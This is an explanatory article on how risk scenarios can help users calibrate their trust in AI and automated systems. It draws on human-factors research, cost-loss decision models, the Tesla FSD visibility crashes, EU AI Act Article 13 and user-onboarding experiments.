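# Risk scenarios for deciding when to trust an AI system

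## What trust calibration is and what a risk scenario adds

A risk scenario briefly describes a situation in which an automated system may fail, the failure itself, and its consequences. Designers, trainers and regulators can give risk scenarios to the system's users, such as drivers whose cars steer themselves on the motorway, doctors who read a computer's suggested diagnosis, or office workers who ask a chatbot to summarise a contract. The purpose is trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust in a system to how well the system performs. A well-calibrated user relies on the system where it performs well, and checks it or takes over where it does not. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and AI researchers have since adopted it.

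### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude of a person who expects an agent, human or machine, to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is still the most common definition in research on trust in AI.

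Reliance is what the person then does, such as engaging the autopilot or accepting the diagnosis. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. In one study they describe, errors by a vehicle navigation aid lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A warning can therefore change users' questionnaire answers without changing their behavior, or the reverse.

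Trustworthiness is how well a system actually performs a given task under given conditions, whatever anyone believes about it. Specifying the task matters a good deal for general-purpose AI, because one language model may summarise, suggest ideas and answer questions, and do some of these better than others. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates a system separately for each task a user wants done. A system can reach the third of four levels for bias and robustness only if its developers tell users the conditions in which they should not use it.

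A user's trust in an AI system can be entirely unrelated to how trustworthy the system is. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. This user would trust the model just as much if somebody made it worse. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good.

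Jacovi and colleagues also make risk a precondition of trust. By their definition, a loan officer trusts AI credit scores only if a wrong score would do damage and the officer understands that a score could be wrong. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) define trust more broadly in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, where they also count the expectation that a machine can complete a task, even if nobody is directly vulnerable to it. They note that people who have not yet watched a machine at work commonly assume that it is perfect. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, these users have no level of trust to adjust, because they see no risk. A risk scenario first shows them that they need to decide whether to trust the machine.

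Lee and See represent calibration as a diagonal line on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the line. The area above the line is overtrust, which can lead to over-reliance, where people accept wrong output. The area below it is distrust, which can lead to under-reliance, where people reject correct output.

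The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows the harm that over-reliance can do. Lee and See report that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper mills where some operators rejected new automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Such losses get less attention because a missed benefit doesn't prompt an accident investigation. Warnings can cause these losses by frightening people away from a system that would have served them well. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

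### Resolution and specificity

A user can have the right amount of trust overall and still make bad decisions, so Lee and See add two properties to calibration.

Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a system's success rate falls from 95% to 50% as conditions worsen, while a user's trust falls from 80 to 75 on a 100-point scale. Resolution is poor because a large change in capability has produced only a small change in trust.

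Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, a driver judges each of a car's functions separately, and may trust the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but not to find its way through roadworks. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment, including when a change in surroundings affects that capability.

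People seem capable of functional specificity. In laboratory experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent controllers. However, these operators had experienced the fault themselves. The usefulness of risk scenarios depends on whether people are as specific when someone only describes a fault to them, which these experiments don't show.

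An argument by Jacovi and colleagues shows how much specificity matters. In an example with invented figures, a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right half of the time, no better than a coin toss. It is right nine times in ten on one half of the cases and one time in ten on the other, and users can tell the two halves apart. A user who knows this pattern can accept the model's answers on the first half, reverse them on the second, and be right 90% of the time. A user who knows only the model's overall accuracy has no way to do better than 50%. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct requires access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and is not really a matter of its general performance.

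### Three questions about risk

Risk analysts have a standard way of writing such patterns down. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce the analysis of any risk to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. The answers form a triplet ⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩ of scenario, probability and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

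*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

The scheme has lasted. Paté-Cornell (2025) still characterises risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios, and cites Kaplan and Garrick for it.

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They argue that a single number is not enough to convey a risk. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner poses less risk to a driver who knows about it. They hold that risk is relative to the observer, and give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked, he would have said that reaching inside was not risky. Users of an automated system are in the same position whenever its developers know of a failure that the users do not.

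Kaplan and Garrick had in mind people who weigh a whole list of scenarios in advance, for instance when deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor. A user in the middle of a task also needs to know whether a scenario is happening now, which the triplet doesn't cover. So a risk scenario for users also needs a cue, a feature of the situation that helps them recognise the scenario, and it often includes an action to take.

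Two complications carry over from risk analysis. The first is that scenarios are really categories. Kaplan and Garrick note that "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. "Fog" likewise covers everything from a haze to near-zero visibility, so whoever writes the scenario has to specify where the danger begins. The second is that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick therefore add a category called "other", with its own probability, for whatever nobody has thought of. A driver who has read only about fog gets no such reminder of other dangers and may assume that low sun is safe.

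### One limitation in four wordings

In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system, which relies on cameras alone, did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis was that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In July NHTSA wrote to Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that their cars had met conditions the system could not handle. The investigation was still open then, and the defect was only alleged.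 Even so, the crashes show why drivers need to know beforehand what to look for. If a car cannot detect that its view has worsened, it will not alert the driver.

Imagine a car with this weakness. One drive in a hundred takes it through thick fog, and on one in twenty of those drives it fails to brake for a vehicle ahead. On all other drives it fails once in two thousand. Its makers could put the limitation to the driver in any of these ways:

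| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | "This system can make mistakes. Stay alert at all times." |
| Overall accuracy figure | "The system completes 99.9% of drives without a failure." |
| Functional description | "The cameras may not detect vehicles ahead in reduced visibility." |
| Risk scenario | "In fog so thick that you can see only a few car lengths of road, the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle, and you could hit it at full speed. It fails to brake on about one such drive in twenty. Take over before you enter the fog." |

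The disclaimer can help the driver decide whether to use the system and how watchful to be in general. But it applies equally on every road and in all weather, so it doesn't give the driver a reason to act at any particular moment. "AI can make mistakes", a line that experimenters have tested with chatbots, is the same kind of warning.

The 99.9% accuracy figure is correct to one decimal place and useful for comparing the car with another car or with the driver's own record. But about half of this car's failures happen on the one drive in a hundred that goes through thick fog. The failure rate is 5% on those drives and 0.05% on the rest. A driver whose trust exactly matched the 99.9% figure would be perfectly calibrated on average but would badly overtrust the car in fog.

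An engineer could decide a good deal from the functional description. An ordinary driver has to work out what counts as reduced visibility, whether this evening's mist qualifies, and what the car will do if it does. This is hard to do at speed, and researchers have compared functional wording with descriptions of scenes to see whether it matters. The functional description has the clear advantage of breadth. It also covers glare and dust, and a driver who had read only the fog scenario would be unprepared for both.

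The risk scenario applies to the road ahead, so the driver can take over now and hand back control when the fog lifts. It also gives a driver who believes it some reason to leave the system on in clear weather, which the disclaimer does not. All this assumes that the driver recognises in time that the fog is the kind the scenario describes.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The case for risk scenarios rests on the hypothesis that users can match a described situation to the one they are in, and so should rely on the system less where it is weak but no less where it is strong. The rival hypothesis is that users take away only a general impression of the system, so a scenario either lowers or raises their trust in every situation. If that impression is bad, both hypotheses predict that a driver who has read about fog will take over sooner in fog. Their predictions differ for clear roads, where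 the driver should rely on the car as much as before under the first hypothesis, but less under the second. An experiment that tests people only in the situation where the system fails therefore cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

Some of the older findings in Lee and See's review support being specific about failures. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error did. People kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Training made air traffic controllers' trust more appropriate when the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation. Describing a failure plausibly makes it more predictable, but training is a much stronger treatment than a paragraph in a manual.

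The same review also gives grounds for the rival hypothesis. Trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour, and vivid single cases stir people's feelings about risk more than abstract data do. An account of a crash in fog is vivid and shows the system at its worst, so it could well lower a driver's trust in the whole car. A scenario could also raise trust generally, since concrete, realistic displays tend to increase it. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Users might take a well-made scenario as proof that the makers have everything under control.

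Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them on the field's most common trust questionnaire. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale from one to the other. A risk scenario, which is largely meant to make users wary where they should be, could therefore make them warier of a system without making them think less of its abilities, and a single trust score would hide that difference.

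Much of the direct evidence on these hypotheses comes from driving simulators, because researchers can use them to stage the same dangerous failure for every participant, with the same fog and timing, without hurting anyone. They can also measure reliance simply by recording whether and when each person takes the wheel, both when the system fails and when it works.

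## Working out when a user should rely on the system

Taking over from an automated car in fog is worthwhile only if the car is likely enough to fail. The threshold depends on how bad a failure would be and what the driver gives up by taking over. These quantities give a simple rule for when to rely on a system, and the rule also shows how much a risk scenario can help the user.

### The threshold

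Suppose that a system's answer is wrong with probability *p*, and that the user can either accept it or check it. A check costs *c* in time, money or effort, and an error that gets through costs *L*. Assume for now that a check catches every error and that correcting one costs nothing extra. Accepting the answer then costs *pL* on average, while checking costs *c* whether or not the answer is right. Checking is cheaper when

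*pL* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/*L*.

If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, the user should check any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Meteorologists have long used the same rule to decide when a forecast should prompt action. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, dates their "cost-loss model" to the early twentieth century and estimates the ratio at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for crews who grit winter roads. A 10% chance of damaging weather is therefore enough for the orchard owner to act, but not the road crew. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) applied similar reasoning to automation in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. To decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures, they weight each one's misses and false alarms by their costs and by how common failures are. Lawyers have a professional version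 of the rule. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), how thoroughly they must verify AI output depends on the task, which largely determines *L*, and on the tool, which largely determines *p*.

### What it is worth to recognise the risky cases

In an invented example, an office worker uses an AI system to find the notice period in contracts. The system is right 95% of the time overall. Its accuracy is 98% on ordinary contracts, which make up nine-tenths of the total, but only 68% on the tenth that have later amendments. An uncaught error is 20 times as bad as having to check an answer, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5%. That chance is 2% for an ordinary contract and 32% for an amended one, so the worker should accept the answers on ordinary contracts and check those on amended ones.

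| What the worker does | Checks per 100 contracts | Uncaught errors per 100 | Average cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Checks every answer | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Checks a random half | 50 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Checks a random tenth | 10 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| Checks only the amended contracts | 10 | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| Checks the contracts that seem amended, with some mistakes | 16 | 2.6 | 0.68 |

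A warning that makes the worker trust the system less in all cases moves them from the first row towards the second. They check more and let fewer errors through, but the average cost stays at 1.00 because each extra check costs as much as it saves. If the rival hypothesis is right and people take only a general impression from a risk scenario, the scenario doesn't lower the average cost here. A worker who learns that amendments cause trouble and acts on it cuts that cost by more than half.

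A worker who checks a random tenth of the contracts checks as many as the ideal worker, but saves nothing because they are the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss. The main calculation probably overstates that loss, since it compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who has something close to hindsight, but a more conservative version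 supported the same conclusions. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to help people tell when the AI is likely to be right or wrong, rather than to adjust their overall trust.

Discrimination does not always improve decisions much. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was consistently better at this than they were, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by sometimes preferring the human's judgement.

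The last row of the table allows for mistakes in recognizing amended contracts, since some amendments sit in a separate file and some contracts only look amended. Suppose the worker spots 70% of the amended contracts and wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary ones. They then make 16 checks per 100 contracts and miss 2.6 errors, at a cost of 0.68. This is still well below 1.00, but two-fifths of the saving is lost. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, extend the cost-loss model to include the probability that people act on a warning. If the worker acts on only half of the flags, the remaining saving halves and the cost rises to about 0.84.

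Richardson defines a forecast's value as the share of the savings from perfect foresight that it delivers. Perfectly recognizing amended contracts delivers 57% of the savings from knowing exactly which answers are wrong, and the imperfect recognition above delivers 34%. He also shows that a forecast is most valuable to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the overall frequency of the event. Both are 5% here, so the example shows the scenario when it is most useful.

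People can direct their checking this way to some extent. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants used a language model that displayed its uncertainty in various forms. With one display, they used web searches to check 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. In the baseline condition, and with a display that marked uncertainty word by word, they did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. In the contract example, checking rates of 34% and 16% would reduce the cost from 1.00 to about 0.83.

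### When blanket caution is right

Now suppose an uncaught error costs 200, because a missed notice period would lock the firm into a bad contract for years. The threshold falls to 0.5%, and even ordinary contracts exceed it. Accepting every answer costs 10 per contract, checking only the amended ones costs 3.7, and checking everything costs 1. Checking everything is also best if an error costs 20 again but a check costs only 0.1. It then costs 0.1 per contract, compared with 0.37 for checking only the amended ones. In both cases the best advice is "check every answer", and a scenario that reassures the worker about ordinary contracts does harm.

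So a scenario improves on blanket advice only if the threshold lies between the error rate of the cases it leads users to accept and that of the cases it leads them to check. With perfect recognition, this range runs from 2% to 32%, so if a check costs 1, an error must cost between about 3 and 50. When workers make mistakes in recognition, they accept some amended contracts and check some ordinary ones. This narrows the range at both ends, so a cue that users often misread is useful to fewer of them. With the recognition rates above, the range is only 3% to 15%, and an error must cost between about 7 and 33.

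Another reason for caution is that the rule minimises average cost and does not account for bad luck. In the original example, accepting everything and checking everything both cost 1.00 on average, but checking costs the same every time, while accepting sometimes leads to an expensive month. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example involving warnings of rare events. The average loss is lowest when the system gives a false alarm on 8% of the days without an event, but a rate of 23% is best for limiting the total loss in a very bad month. Someone who cannot absorb a run of errors should therefore check at lower probabilities than *c*/*L*.

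### When checks miss errors

Real checks do miss errors, and correcting an error takes work. The user can also do the task without the system. Let *d* be the share of errors that a check catches, and let *m* be the cost of doing the task oneself, including the mistakes one would make. If an error that the check catches means doing the task again, the three options cost, on average:

- accepting: *pL*
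- checking: *c* + *p*[*dm* + (1 − *d*)*L*]
- doing it oneself: *m*

Checking now beats accepting when *p* > *c*/[*d*(*L* − *m*)], which is always a higher threshold than *c*/*L*. Suppose a check of a contract catches 80% of errors and reading the contract in full costs 4. The worker should then accept answers with less than an 8% chance of error, check those between 8% and 42%, and ignore the system above 42%. Amended contracts, at 32%, are still worth checking. Checking everything now costs more than checking nothing (1.36 against 1.00), while checking only the amended contracts costs 0.69. In this example, imperfect checks therefore strengthen the case for checking selectively.

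With these costs, checking the answer is never the best choice if it catches fewer than 31% of errors. The worker should then accept the answer when the chance of error is below 20% and do the task alone when it is above. A driver in fog is in a similar position. Watching the road while the car drives leaves little time to catch a failure to brake, so the scenario has to advise the driver to take over, not just to stay alert.

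*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a condition of the same form and fits its model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 medical conditions. The clinician was right on 45% of cases alone, the AI on 37%, and the clinician with the AI on 39%. Under the fitted model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, although checking took more than half as long as reading the case unaided. This estimate is indirect and covers one person, so it doesn't show how common such poor checking is. However, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives.

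*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that high stakes can make an imperfect check pointless. The paper studies software agents that act on stored information, such as a customer's address, but the mathematics also applies to a person deciding whether to use an AI's answer. As the loss from an error grows, the best choice can move from acting, to checking first, to not acting at all. A check is useful only if its result could change what one does. Suppose a check gives the right verdict nine times in ten. An amended contract that passes it still has a 5% chance of error. If setting the system's answer aside means a fixed loss of 4, then once an error would mean a loss of more than about 80, even an answer that passes is not worth accepting, and the worker may as well skip the check.

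### Where users depart from the rule

Users seem to respond to both *c* and *L*. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treats over-reliance as a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the loss from an error was more salient. A vivid scenario could therefore lead users to check more everywhere, even if their trust didn't change, because the consequence it describes makes *L* more salient and *L* applies to every case.

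Applying the rule also requires deciding whose losses count. If the firm loses 20 from an error but the worker loses only 2, the worker's own threshold is 50%, and it is rational for them not to check even amended contracts. Huang and colleagues show that workers can check too little for this reason, without any bias or misplaced trust. The remedy is to change the incentives or make checking easier, since a clearer scenario would not change the worker's choice.

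People may choose the wrong threshold even when the losses are their own to weigh. Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect tuberculosis but cannot confirm it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. The threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and of treatment is 2% to 3%. Doctors may set theirs higher because they give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. If AI users misjudge their thresholds as badly, a scenario that gives an accurate likelihood could still lead to a poor decision, so there is reason to include an advised action too. But Richardson points out that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's cost-loss ratio, so the same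 advice will not suit everyone.

More information can lead to worse decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational person who receives AI advice and then chooses how much further information to pay for. If there are two possibilities, such as a right answer and a wrong one, the advice never makes the final decision worse on average. With three, it can make a doctor, for example, confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the decision. With four, it can draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most. The argument should also apply to a risk scenario, or to any other information a person receives before checking.

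Finally, the rule assumes that users know *p*, but they have to learn it. In a simulation by Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, users learn how good the AI is only by verifying its answers, and they overestimate it when they accept answers unchecked. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, find a similar need for monitoring in a model of users and developers. In that model, safe systems become widespread only if the penalties for unsafe ones exceed the extra cost of safety and users are able to check at least occasionally. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even below the threshold. If an update made the contract system wrong on 10% of ordinary contracts, every contract would need checking, but a worker who opened only the amended ones would have no way of noticing.

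## Finding and choosing the scenarios to describe

To write useful risk scenarios, developers have to find the cases where the system fails often enough to justify a check, then work out which of these failures users don't already expect. Most of the usual sources show where a system fails but not where users misjudge it.

### Where candidate scenarios come from

Car makers can start from hazard analysis. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken but its design can't handle a situation. Under the standard, engineers identify "triggering conditions" in a driving scene, such as low sun or worn lane markings, that can set off hazardous behaviour. The condition, the behaviour and the harm it can lead to make up most of a risk scenario. Hazard analysis can also uncover a danger before it hurts anyone, but engineers can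 list only what occurs to them. They may also describe a condition as the sensors register it, for example as low contrast, which means little to a driver.

Incident records contain failures that engineers did not foresee. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. They used three language models to pick out cases in which people had relied on a system without adequately checking or supervising it, and counted a case only if all three models agreed. Such cases became more numerous between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and made up a sustained share of all incidents. In one incident they mention, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases, unaware that a language model had invented them. That incident supplies a situation, a failure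 and a consequence, but not a likelihood, because nobody recorded how often lawyers asked for precedents and got real ones. Records also leave out failures that nobody noticed, and they rarely include the losses from under-reliance. They can also become outdated when a system changes. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA counted.

Test results can supply the missing likelihoods if developers break them down by type of case. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a group of cases is worth teaching users about:

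- coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers
- error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A group with high coverage accounts for much of the system's total error. A warning about a group with a high error ratio is less often a false alarm. Stringham and colleagues applied the measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require, with a minimum error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. They excluded one skill on which accuracy was zero. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups above the minimum, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. Most of GPT-4o's errors were in groups where it was usually right, so warnings about those groups would more often be false alarms.

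The right minimum error ratio depends on the user's costs, as Stringham and colleagues recognise. Under the checking rule, a check is worthwhile when the error ratio exceeds *c*/(*L* − *c*), so a minimum of 0.5 suits someone for whom an error costs three times as much as a check. For the office worker with the contracts, an error costs 20 times as much as a check, so the right minimum is about 0.05. The amended contracts are the ones worth checking, with an error ratio of 0.47 and 64% of the errors, but a fixed minimum of 0.5 would have excluded them.

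Tests reveal only the failures that their cases trigger, and evaluators can break down results only by categories that somebody has labelled. A benchmark also rarely has the same mix of cases as a user's working week.

Developers can use published taxonomies of risk, which some researchers have turned into cards for chatbots, to find kinds of failure they haven't met. But a category such as "misinformation" is too abstract for a user to recognise on a screen. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes one way to get from categories to situations. The study developed a taxonomy of failures by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and used it to analyse 6,623 reported failures. For each category, it sampled 10 to 15 of these reports and used a language model to write three scenarios based on them. It then showed the scenarios to people who use agents and asked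 how they would put things right. Their answers can also supply actions to recommend. A model may add details that no real case contained, so someone should compare its scenarios with the reports.

Developers can also ask users what goes wrong. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants readily named erroneous outputs, but few mentioned failures that start in development, such as problematic data collection. The researchers attribute this to people noticing the failures that affect them directly. Participants' answers added four failure modes to the researchers' starting taxonomy, including over-reliance and badly written prompts. But users are a poor source for dangers they haven't yet encountered. If developers know of a failure that users never mention, that is some reason to describe it.

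### What EU law will require

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to pass on some of what they find. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires them to supply instructions for use with each system. Among other things, the instructions must state:

- the accuracy to expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether in intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
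- when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people.

This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published on 24 July 2026 (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

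Article 13 comes close to requiring risk scenarios, since it covers two of their main parts, a circumstance and the risk it creates. But it doesn't require a cue that users could recognise, and a provider could probably comply with a functional description. The instructions are also written for the "deployer", which is usually the organisation that uses the system. A hospital's doctors might never see the list of dangerous circumstances, because Article 13 itself doesn't require the hospital to show it to them. The instructions must also be "concise" and "complete", which is difficult when a system has many weaknesses, so somebody still has to choose which circumstances to show users.

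### Comparing users' trust with engineers' ratings

One way to choose scenarios is to look for situations where users' expectations differ from the developers'. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, did this for a small automated car that a Dutch research programme was developing for a university campus. Three engineers who had worked on the car's control and path-planning software viewed nine urban scenes, shown from above and in good weather, and rated how reliably the finished car would handle each one, from 1 (it could not do so safely) to 5 (perfectly).

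The researchers then built the same scenes in a driving simulator for 62 students and university employees, none of whom had used an automated car. The simulated car drove up to each situation and the experimenter paused the drive. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle what came next, and never found out whether it could. The table gives the median ratings.

| What the car had to do | Engineers | Users | Users' trust |
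|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake a stationary bus | 4 | 3 | Too low |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 4 | 3 | Too low |
| Deal with a completely closed road | 4 | 3 | Too low |
| Give way to a truck coming from the right | 3 | 4 | Too high |
| Take a blind uphill bend with oncoming traffic | 4 | 5 | Too high |
| Steer around three traffic cones | 4 | 4 | In line |
| Take a bend with parked cars on both sides | 4 | 4 | In line |
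| Pass a car still partly in its lane, with oncoming traffic | 4 | 4 | In line |
| Enter a busy roundabout | 4 | 4 | In line |

These results suggest that the truck and blind bend scenes most need a warning. Most participants thought the car would cross the junction safely, but the engineers worried that it might not detect the truck. Users already worry about the crosswalk, and if the engineers are right, drivers need reassurance there rather than a warning. An overall trust score would have hidden these differences between scenes.

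The study's weakness is its benchmark, the median rating from three engineers. The car was not ready for road tests, so nobody knew its real reliability, and Walker and colleagues state that they measured whether users agreed with the engineers, not whether users were right. Their statistical test treats the median as an exact value, which can hide disagreement among the engineers. The roundabout's median is 4, for example, but the reported spread is so wide that one engineer must have given it a 1, the rating for a scene that the car should ideally never encounter. The comparison still counts users' trust in the roundabout as well calibrated. The engineers also saw the scenes from above, whereas participants saw only what a driver would see.

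The method also compares only scenes that somebody thought to include. All nine scenes had good weather, so the comparison could not have revealed a problem with fog.

### Finding the cases in users' behaviour

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, address both problems by starting from correct answers and from what people actually do. Their algorithm searches for regions, meaning groups of similar cases, in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't or ignore it when they should. It works as follows:

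1. Researchers collect cases with known answers. They record how people answer alone, what the AI answers, and whether people use the AI's answer when they can see it.
2. A neural network converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together in a mathematical space.
3. The program searches that space for a region and an instruction to go with it, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". It adjusts the region's centre, size and shape to make the gain as large as possible, where gain = Σ (loss with people's present behaviour − loss if they followed the instruction), summed over the cases in the region.
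4. The program penalises regions that are too small, too large or too mixed for one instruction to suit most of their cases. It keeps a region if the gain is large enough, recalculates people's losses as if they now followed that instruction, and looks for the next region.
5. A language model reads captions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside, and writes a description that distinguishes them. The program then finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model gets both as counterexamples and rewrites the description, several times if necessary.

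In an example of the last step, the region consists of night-time pictures of motorways without cars. The first description does not mention that the roads have no cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. A picture of a busy city street at night then turns up as a counterexample, so the revised description specifies an uncongested road.

The algorithm skips regions where the AI often fails but everyone already ignores it, because they yield no gain, though a list of the AI's errors would include them. The algorithm also needs data on how people behave. For the road images below, Mozannar and colleagues had human responses to only 400 pictures and used statistical models to predict responses to the rest. The search is also unreliable. When they planted known regions in simulated data, the regions it found barely matched the planted ones for road images (0.02 on a scale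 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The match was better for exam questions, at 0.17.

#### Traffic lights

In the main experiment, people judged whether blurred road pictures contained a traffic light, with help from an AI detector about as accurate as they were. Each condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 pictures. All of them first saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on a few types of picture. Those who received the full onboarding then had a lesson on each region, in which they judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw the region's description, its instruction and more pictures from it.

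A control group received a reduced onboarding with only practice and feedback, without any descriptions or instructions. Its examples came from regions that another algorithm had found.

| Condition | Accuracy | Answers taken from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Full onboarding | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Practice and feedback only | 80.4% | 24.4% |
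| Instructions on screen during the task, no onboarding | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| Full onboarding and instructions on screen | 79.9% | 66.5% |

Only the full onboarding was significantly better than no onboarding (adjusted p = 0.042). Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the regions, and not just practice, contributed to the improvement. But they did not compare the full and reduced versions directly. The two differ by 2.2 points, and the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be chance. Practice and feedback alone were associated with more than half of the improvement.

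The descriptions themselves give another reason for doubt. One region is described as "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any picture taken from a car, so nobody could use it as a cue. If participants learned anything from the regions, it was probably from the example pictures.

#### Exam questions

The second experiment used multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, and participants saw GPT-3.5-turbo's answer with a one-sentence explanation. The descriptions were much clearer (for example, "Questions focus on US politics, government, and history"), but onboarding had no effect on accuracy, which was 75.0% without it and 74.4% with it. Showing instructions on screen without onboarding seemed to lower accuracy to 69.8%, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

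Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was little left to gain, because the AI was 20 points better than people working alone and its explanations often revealed that it was unsure. The comparison group had also seen the introductory card, which listed the AI's accuracy by subject, including 43% for machine learning and 86% for psychology and sociology. So the result shows that the lessons added nothing to a short table, not that telling people about weak subjects is useless.

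#### A later test

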